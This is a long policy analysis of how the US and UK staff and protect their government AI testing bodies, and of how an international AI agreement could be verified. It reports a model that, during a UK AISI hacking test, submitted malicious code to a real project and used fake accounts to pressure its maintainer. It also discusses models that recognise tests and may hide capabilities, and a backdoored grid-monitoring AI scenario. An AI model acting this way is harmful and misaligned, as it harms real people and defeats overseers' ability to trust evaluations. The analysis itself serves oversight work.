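The largest recent experiment is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for up to two years. OPM advertises the jobs and reviews applicants, and agencies then choose people and pay their salaries. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to provide $50 million so that OPM can pay a third of each salary. For 1,000 recruits, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

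More than 35,000 people registered for Tech Force in the first month, but recruits were slow to start work. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), agencies had hired about 200 people by May, of whom only ten had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half of the original goal of 1,000. At the pace since June, the program would reach that goal in about May 2027.

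Some officials blame the old rules. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained that onboarding new staff takes too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's program for approving cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave, which may discourage other managers from reporting problems.

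The Tech Force shows that the government can recruit hundreds of engineers in a year. It is weaker evidence that the government can recruit the staff a testing body needs most, because building software for an agency doesn't require the skills to judge whether a frontier model could attack a power grid. However, in his June order on AI, President Trump asked OPM to use the program for more cybersecurity hiring.

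### Other ways to bring people in

American agencies have several existing routes for hiring outsiders, and think tanks have proposed more:

| Route | Who can come | How long | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule A, for a critical need | Almost anyone | 30 days, renewable once | The agency |
| Schedule A, for academics | University faculty | Up to 130 working days a year | The agency |
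| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | No limit if the work is occasional | The agency, or the person's usual employer if they waive government pay |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Two years, renewable once | The agency, the lender or both |
| Highly Qualified AI Experts (proposed) | Up to 20 experts chosen by an agency head or chief AI officer | Not specified | The agency, above the usual pay range |
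| Reserve (proposed) | Experts who keep their outside jobs | Up to 130 days a year | The agency, with a possible top-up from the employer |

Schedule A is a set of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. The Office of Personnel Management can add exceptions without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies fairly quickly. But people hired this way still earn ordinary government salaries. The proposed Highly Qualified AI Experts program would copy a Pentagon scheme that can pay specialists more, though Congress would have to pass it. Twenty such hires would nearly double the US center's staff.

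Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, by contrast, the expert remains attached to the university or nonprofit that lends them. The agency first confirms that the lender is eligible, then negotiates who will pay and signs an agreement for that person. The lender can pay the whole salary, so the government can get an expensive expert at little or no cost. But companies can't lend staff under the Act, and the lender can end the arrangement at any time. A Pentagon exchange program already lets company employees do similar stints, and LawAI and AFPI both want to allow this across government.

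Fellowships can handle the recruiting for agencies. In June 2026 Horizon, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices on a shortened timetable. It says some agencies with important duties under the June directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff, so even one extra person can matter. FAS reports more than 3,700 applicants for its own program, but as the Tech Force showed, far more people can apply than start work.

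The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. The foundation could support visiting researchers, which would help the US center as long as it is part of NIST. The bill wouldn't raise the General Schedule pay limit for the center's permanent employees.

### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI's plan is for emergencies in which the government needs outside experts within days. It doesn't try to solve the problem of permanent staffing. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people working at the companies know the newest systems best. Its researchers interviewed current and former officials and outside AI security experts, then worked out seven emergencies that could happen within two to five years. They sorted the people needed into eight groups:

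- researchers who work on understanding and controlling models
- evaluators who test models and look for weaknesses
- specialists in how several AI agents behave together
- engineers who can monitor, restore or shut down AI systems
- defenders who protect models from theft, tampering and hidden back doors
- specialists who stop people from misusing AI products
- investigators who trace contaminated or leaked data
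- assessors who compare a company's safety controls with official standards

Some of these experts work in government, but most work elsewhere. LawAI therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps. A central office would recruit members, get them security clearances, check their finances for conflicts of interest and train them with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. Members would keep their usual jobs until the office called them up. They would then receive government pay, possibly with a top-up from their employers, and have job protection similar to that of military reservists.

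The choice of agency would affect recruitment. The Department of Homeland Security already has emergency staff and responsibility for infrastructure, but several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI that they would be less willing to join a program there. NIST understands the technology better but has little experience with emergencies. The Energy Department has scientists and secure laboratories, but crisis response isn't its main job.

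The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adopted a similar idea in June. It gave OPM 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government, and told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers. OPM only had to "initiate efforts" by the deadline, around the start of October, so it could have met it without recruiting anyone. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and pointed to slow clearances, disputes over intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay.

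A reserve could be inexpensive to prepare. LawAI puts the cost of a new Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little over $1 million. Training would cost extra, as would pay during emergencies. The government should probably clear far more people than it expects to call up, because companies and universities may need the same experts during a crisis.

### Staffing a response to an attack on the power grid

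One of LawAI's scenarios shows where the time would go. Several regional grid operators share an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. They notice small, unexplained changes in power flows, but the AI keeps reporting that all is well. It has also stopped flagging a kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a hostile country had invaded an American ally. The operators suspect the country hid a back door in the AI, but switching the AI off would leave the grid without its shared defences.

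The federal government forms a task force. LawAI's list for this scenario includes six of the eight groups, leaving out the specialists in product misuse and the assessors of safety controls. Outside experts would look for the back door, check whether other infrastructure was affected, and design a way for people to override the system while keeping the power on.

Suppose the task force wants a professor who studies back doors, a tester from a nonprofit and an engineer from a frontier company, and none of them has a security clearance. An agency could appoint the professor under the academic version of Schedule A without negotiating with the university. Borrowing the tester through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would normally take three to six months. The Act doesn't cover the engineer, so the agency would probably use a critical-need appointment, which can last 60 days at most. If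 the engineer's Secret clearance took several months, the appointment would end before the clearance was granted.

An interim clearance might make this arrangement work, but the task force couldn't be sure that every agency involved would accept it. If the three already belonged to a reserve, they would have clearances, computer accounts and some experience of working with officials, so they could start within days.

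The ethics office would still have to wait until the emergency to check that none of the three had a financial interest in the company whose model was involved, because nobody could know in advance which company that would be. The engineers who built the grid's AI would know the most about it but have the clearest conflict. They could help as company representatives, but the government would need other people to judge whether their explanations were right.

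### Can company employees be impartial?

US criminal law forbids federal employees to work on matters that directly affect their own finances or those of an organization they work for or are negotiating with for a job. A government tester discussing a job with OpenAI, for example, couldn't take part in an official decision that would directly affect OpenAI. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part.

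These rules make sense, but they are hard on people whose pay includes company shares. Permanent employees often have to sell shares that conflict with their job. Someone joining the government for three weeks is unlikely to do that, so the proposals for a reserve would make members "special government employees", who can serve up to 130 days a year and keep their company salary. This status relaxes some of the rules, but not the criminal ban on doing government work that affects one's own finances.

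Critics worry that companies would use such arrangements to influence the officials who oversee them. LawAI replies that the work would be short and technical, and that Congress could keep borrowed staff out of policy decisions and require agencies to report each use of the power. This reply is convincing for repairing a compromised grid, but less so for evaluations, because a tester can make a model look safer than it is by giving it poor tools.

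Having company staff test only other companies' models wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. An Anthropic engineer testing an OpenAI model would have a reason to find faults and might learn a competitor's secrets. There are only about five frontier developers, so that engineer would have a stake in almost every evaluation. Company staff are probably more useful for building tests, training officials and responding to emergencies, while permanent government staff or academics evaluate particular models.

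Agencies can also use contractors. Most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees don't apply to them, and an agency that already has a suitable contract can usually arrange work within weeks. But contractors can't entirely replace a government's permanent testing staff, because an agency must have enough experts of its own to supervise contractors and can't let them make its decisions.

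### When outsiders pay for government staff

A related worry is that whoever pays for an expert may gain influence over policy. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a foundation can fund a university or nonprofit, which then lends someone to an agency. Senator Chuck Grassley has started reviewing how agencies use the Act to bring in privately employed people. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies.

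Supporters can reply that the government office directs the fellow's work, and that without the money it might have no expert. People on these assignments also generally must follow the same ethics rules as federal employees. Those rules limit obvious favours, but a funder can still influence which kinds of people apply and which problems get attention. If a foundation paid only for experts on rogue AI, an agency might end up with several of them but none who understood fraud.

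Publishing the source of each fellow's pay would let outsiders look for such patterns. A foundation for NIST could also pool donations so that no donor could choose a particular person. But donors can stop giving, and a testing body needs the same people for years, so outside money is better suited to temporary projects than to the center's core staff.

### Do the experts stay?

Hiring figures can hide a high turnover. If an agency hires 20 people a year and 20 leave, it stays the same size but keeps losing what they have learned. The available numbers are thin:

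| Body or program | Recruitment or losses | Why the number is hard to interpret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff by March 2026 (DSIT) | It doesn't show how many people have left |
| US center | Slightly over 20 staff in 2025 (LawAI); 20–30 in March 2026 (Salvador and colleagues) | The budget pays for only 22 to 28 |
| US Tech Force | About 500 at work by November 2026 (FedScoop) | It covers many kinds of engineer, and few have served a full year |
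| Homeland Security's AI Corps | About 50 hired in 2024; a number had left by 2025 (LawAI) | The government was offering staff a deal to resign |
| CISA | About a third of staff lost in the year to June 2026 (Horizon) | It covers all staff, not only AI experts |

Some members of Homeland Security's AI Corps took the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation, part of a wider effort to shrink the federal workforce. The losses there and at CISA don't show that AI experts leave for higher salaries. A government that encourages its staff to leave will have trouble keeping experts whatever it pays them. CISA lost staff while the White House was giving it more AI work, including help with a secret test of models' hacking skills.

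Salvador and colleagues add that technologists see federal offices as slow and lacking prestige. They cite a 2018 figure that government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. The figure suggests that government struggles to recruit young people, but it predates the AI boom and doesn't show why anyone turned a job down.

The American government doesn't seem to know how many AI experts it has. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the Pentagon had trouble identifying its AI workforce, and LawAI's interviews suggested that no complete list of cleared AI security specialists exists. LawAI wants each agency to record how many experts it has, along with their skills and clearances. This would help in an emergency, but it would not show whether pay, delay or politics was driving people away.

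To find that out, testing bodies would need to publish a few more numbers about their technical posts:

- how many job offers candidates refused, and why
- how many days passed between an application and the first day at work
- what share of recruits remained after one, two and three years
- how many of those who left went to AI companies

The European Commission plans to add about 40 safety and compliance staff in 2027, which will test whether it can hire the experts it needs. Congress could test the same thing in the US by giving the US center the $27 million that the administration requested, enough to roughly double its staff. If many of the center's posts were still empty a year later, a lack of money for more posts would not be its main problem.

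## Does government testing change decisions, and can it stay independent?

A government test changes a decision only if the testers get access to the model, find something, and tell someone who can act on it, and a company's engineers or a minister then do something they would not otherwise have done. British tests met all of these conditions in 2026, though they usually led only to advice. American test results reached senior officials, who seem to have based their decisions on other grounds.

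### What companies and ministers did with British findings

OpenAI's and Anthropic's model documents credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which shows that the institute had access to the models and told the companies what it found. Transformer notes that the same documents list none from the US center, but it doesn't describe the vulnerabilities or say which ones the companies fixed. A company might fix a vulnerability before release, monitor for people who exploit it, or accept it, and a count doesn't show which it did. The documents are therefore better evidence that the institute can find vulnerabilities than that its findings change companies' decisions.

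These documents are also weak evidence that the US center finds nothing, because companies choose what to put in them and some of the center's findings may be secret.

British ministers have acted on a test result at least once. On 15 April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Their letter cited UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable than earlier models, and urged businesses to improve their basic security and prepare for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. The letter did not require businesses to comply or put limits on Mythos. But a bank deciding how quickly to repair its software could rely on a government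 measurement as well as Anthropic's account of its own product.

UK AISI made its most alarming finding of the year by accident. In July it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, because a real attacker would have it, and used a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that this caused no real-world harm.

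The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August, although it embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. The two then investigated the model's behaviour separately and published their results on the same day in October. The clearest practical change was to the institute's own testing. The institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

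The riskiest tests were still suspended when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, so UK AISI could not have run them even with early access. A country that relies on one testing team loses its most important tests whenever that team has to stop.

### Reaching the prime minister

In May 2026 Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer attributed the institute's influence partly to her double role, its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

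Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister later. The earlier arrangement depended on one person holding both jobs, which made it vulnerable to her departure.

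The institute could still reach the prime minister. On 29 November its directors wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon.

In the letter, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They were very uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The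 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham was less cautious, saying the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' Reuters story attributes that phrase to the institute, but the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows it as Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter. Small shifts in attribution like this are one reason to publish what testers write, which here lets anyone compare the prime minister's words with the directors'.

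Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. He also gave the institute the new task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but that money came from a Budget that preceded the letter.

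It is hard to say how much of the rest would have happened anyway. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the committee that people in the AI companies had also asked for intervention. The letter probably affected the timing and strength of his statements more than their direction. Nothing he announced that day requires a company to change a model.

### Models that suspect a test

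A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. In an alignment evaluation, UK AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 acted as its developers and users intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

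The figure makes good results much harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is looking, or even that it concluded each time that it was in a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute runs 500 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If every run counts, the institute can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.6% of such situations. If it trusts only the 4% of runs in which the model never considered that it might be in a test, it has 20 runs left and can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

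Ignoring the other 480 runs is probably too strict, because many models may act the same way whether or not they suspect a test. But the results alone don't show how many of those runs to trust.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test changes what its models do. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The 43% and UK AISI's 96% come from different tests and count different things, so neither figure corrects the other.

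Suspecting that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, even though a company could dismiss it as something a model does only in tests. The July incident supports their recommendation, because the maintainer was a real person.

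Good behaviour in tests is harder for governments to act on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training, which would give a minister good reason to trust the newer models. The other is that newer models are more aware of being tested, in which case a minister would learn very little from the improvement.

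An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how models would behave without human control. That seems too pessimistic about tests that end badly, since UK AISI learned a good deal from Mythos 5. The argument also applies mainly to behaviour, not capability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A low score is less reliable, because a model might hide a skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may suspect tests more often, than the company believes.

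Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI models seem to recognise tests without being programmed to, but the remedy could be similar. Testers could examine records of what models do in ordinary use, with protection for users' privacy. Companies hold those records, so testers would need more access than most voluntary agreements seem to provide.

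### How officials decided on Mythos and Fable

The US center seems to have completed the early steps before the American export controls of June 2026. It had tested Mythos and Fable, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what they could do, but other people made the decision to impose the controls.

According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Department export controls head Jeffrey Kessler, and three White House aides. None of them worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

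Similar bargaining shaped the effort to reopen access. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on it, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, kept pushing for terms closer to what David Sacks and the industry preferred. The center also played a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

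Politicians should make decisions like these, because a test can show how well Fable attacks a network but not whether keeping the model from foreigners is worth the damage to an American company and to relations with allies. However, officials published no expert assessment, as Londoño complained, so outsiders can't compare the decision with the evidence. If the center found Fable no more dangerous than its rivals, the controls were probably a mistake or served some other purpose. If it found something alarming, officials need to explain why they later let the model return. The public knows about the process mostly from anonymous sources, so the center may have had more influence than it appears to have.

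### Two directors and a vacancy

The center was poorly placed to argue with anyone because it kept losing its leader. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Two reports agree that he was out within days but differ on how it happened. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

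An administration could reasonably object to a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's models because of the possible conflict of interest. But the Commerce official whom Mitchell quotes didn't give that reason, and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported on 21 July that Fall had left after three months without giving a reason, so his departure is weak evidence of political pressure. The head of NIST has since also been the center's acting director, according to ABC News. Someone running all of NIST has less time to defend one small office, and the next permanent director will know how briefly the last two lasted.

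### The order to stop publishing

In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this instruction on 9 June, about three days before the export controls. So when officials acted against Fable, the center could not tell the public what its tests of Fable had found.

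Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report. Officials described it as a pause while they implemented Trump's 2 June executive order. They were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order also assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. Some officials complained that this gave a new group work the center was already doing.

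The security argument has some merit. An attacker could follow a detailed report on how testers got past a model's safeguards. Criminals could use even a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to try first. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that the center's staff may not, so involving the agency makes sense.

These reasons justify keeping dangerous details secret, but not halting all public reports. The center did publish an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 over the summer, so the order may not have fully applied to foreign models. If so, the public can read the government's assessment of a Chinese model but not of the American models that far more Americans use.

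Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's efforts to secure critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he wanted the center to work alongside the NSA, and asked the administration to let the center publish research "to the extent possible". He argued, more on grounds of competition than danger, that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

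Budd's letter shows that the president's opponents are not the only ones who object to the secrecy. The letter doesn't seem to have changed much. In August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

### Reporting to the White House

In the same November story, published by ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS, the group that wants a much larger center, said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

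Other people think being closer to the president would bring the center prominence and perhaps money. This is plausible, because powerful officials have recently taken little notice of the center. IFP and FAS both want it to have direct access to senior officials, and UK AISI benefited from having such access. If Fall had been in the first discussions of Mythos, his staff's results might have counted for more.

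However, both plans would increase access for a center that could also make its own public statements. Under the arrangement the Associated Press describes, the center would be closer to the White House while it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing. If the White House disliked a finding, few people outside government would learn of it. An informal arrangement also leaves no clear record of who asked for a change.

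The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to its new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science and technology council, which is chaired by Sacks, an opponent of government approval of models. The council's report could still be good, but it wouldn't replace publishing what the government's own testers found.

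British testers are not legally independent either. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and Burnham asked for the directors' letter to be made public. A prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private. The institute has had more freedom to publish mainly because recent governments have wanted it to publish, and that could change after an election or a reshuffle.

### When testers depend on companies

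Companies can put pressure on testers too, because testers need their permission to see unreleased models. On 4 August, UK AISI published its report on Mythos 5's attack, and four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Retaliation is not the most likely explanation, since the White House later asked American companies to temporarily withhold models from British testers, and Anthropic kept working with the institute on the July incident. But a tester that relies on a company's goodwill may still worry that another critical report will lose it access to the next model.

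UK AISI's main protection is publicity. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld the model, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A company that wants a reputation for safety will want to avoid that kind of attention. But this pressure works only if the withholding becomes public, and it works less well on a company that doesn't care about its reputation with British politicians.

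Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. METR (2026), which assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before the two agreed on the final text. METR was not paid, but it depended on Anthropic for access and information. The disclosure helps readers, but they still can't see the first draft. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, complained to Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, but didn't address the redactions.

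Some redactions are legitimate, since an evaluator may learn trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A government tester could handle disputes over redactions better if the law specified who makes the final decision. When access is voluntary, a company that loses a dispute over one report can refuse to cooperate on the next.

### What protected car safety testing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety agency, has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. It makes a useful comparison because it isn't very independent on paper. It belongs to the Transportation Department, and the president can dismiss its head at any time. Here is how it compares with the two AI testing bodies:

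| Safeguard | NHTSA | US center | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties set in law | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed term for its head | No | No | None in law |
| Duty to publish | Crash ratings must appear on new-car labels | None; public reports halted in June 2026 | None, but it publishes often |
| Budget | Its own appropriation from Congress | $10 million a year, through NIST | Through its parent ministry |
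| How it gets products to test | Buys cars from dealers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

NHTSA had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2017 to May 2022, a far longer gap than the US center has had. It still tested cars and published ratings, largely because the law required it to and Congress funded the work.

The law also limited what politicians could do with the agency's evidence. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the cancellation, and the agency issued a new version of the rule the next year. Officials could still change policy, but they had to explain how the change fitted the evidence. It would have been hard to make officials do the same for Mythos and Fable, because American export controls are largely exempt from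 the legal requirements the Court applied in the airbag case.

NHTSA also failed to act on a deadly defect. Faulty ignition switches in some General Motors cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In 2007 and 2010, NHTSA staff considered investigating airbag failures in those cars, but decided against it both times. General Motors did not begin its recall until 2014, though some of its engineers had known about the switch for years. Its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the agency's data and the training of its staff. Legal duties didn't make up for the agency's lack of expertise or the company's withholding of information.

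A fixed term for the director would probably help the US center least. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, even though Congress had provided a five-year term and protection against dismissal. A court might treat the center's director differently because the post has much less power, but few directors would want to sue the president to keep the job.

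A separate budget would stop NIST from moving the center's money elsewhere, but it wouldn't lead Congress to give the center more money. It could also make it harder to add money from NIST's larger research account, which is IFP's quickest route to a bigger center. Duties set in law would be more useful, as NHTSA's long vacancy suggests, and the bill to codify the center would create some. But that bill leaves publication to the director, and a director whom the White House can replace within days is unlikely to publish something it wants kept quiet.

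A legal duty to publish would deal with this more directly. The law could require the center to release its main conclusions within a fixed time, except for details that would help an attacker. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and the same period could work here. Under a 90-day rule, the center would have had to publish its main conclusions about Fable by about 10 September 2026. Officials could still have imposed the export controls in June, but they would have known that the public could soon compare their decision with those conclusions.

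## Could an international agreement be checked, and would it work without the United States or China?

A government that slows its own AI companies under a treaty takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rival has done the same. With today's verification methods, the parties to an agreement could check each other's compliance with a crude rule, such as an order to switch off large data centers, much better than with a precise one, such as a cap on the size of training runs. IFP therefore warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

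### What each side would need to know

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size unless it passes tests they both accept. Each government would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are running, and whether the model in use is the one that passed. A country could cheat by lying to inspectors about a known site or by using a secret one.

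In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually catch both kinds of cheating. They describe six largely independent methods, three using hardware and three using people. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so universities and most companies could carry on as before. They also note that proving a country kept a rule doesn't show that the rule made anyone safer.

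### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, while a hidden data center may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips a country declares and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could start immediately if governments let them in.

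Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each one. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device send the replies from the building where the chip was declared to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require similar location checks to prevent smuggling.

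Tracking works badly for chips that a country bought before tracking began, smuggled in or made at home. Developers can also rent chips abroad, which even a complete count of the chips in their own country would miss. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, through a cloud service.

Satellite images, heat sensors and electricity records can reveal a large computing site without anyone's permission, because new power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. But images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and a country could hide a few thousand chips in an existing factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. IFP still wants American intelligence agencies to get better at detecting such sites, because inspecting known sites achieves little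 if a rival has a large unknown one.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

The owner of a known site could log every job its chips run. Inspectors would check that the log was accurate and that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run. They could test the log by rerunning a random sample of jobs. The reruns would require a computer that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and someone would first have to build it. A cheater might also design code or data to fool the rerun.

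Power meters are a simpler way to check. Training a model usually draws more electricity than running a finished one, and in more coordinated peaks. Early evidence suggests that telling the two uses apart may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything, according to IFP. It is not yet known whether this would work if a site disguised its power use.

Network taps would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the log. Engineers could fit some versions to existing equipment, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but both countries would have to trust the manufacturer, and Chinese officials would have good reason to fear a back door in an American chip.

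Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently join a huge training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors would mostly have to check cabling rather than code. This looks like one of the more practical ideas, although it would work less well against training methods in which a model spends most of its time producing practice answers.

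In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years. Two years later, IFP reports that most promising verification technologies have not become working prototypes. It also says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of the problem. The slow progress is only weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because so few people have tried to solve it.

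### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology. A secret training run takes engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own governments. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who exposed Israel's nuclear weapons work in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. And as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

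### Checking that a model passed

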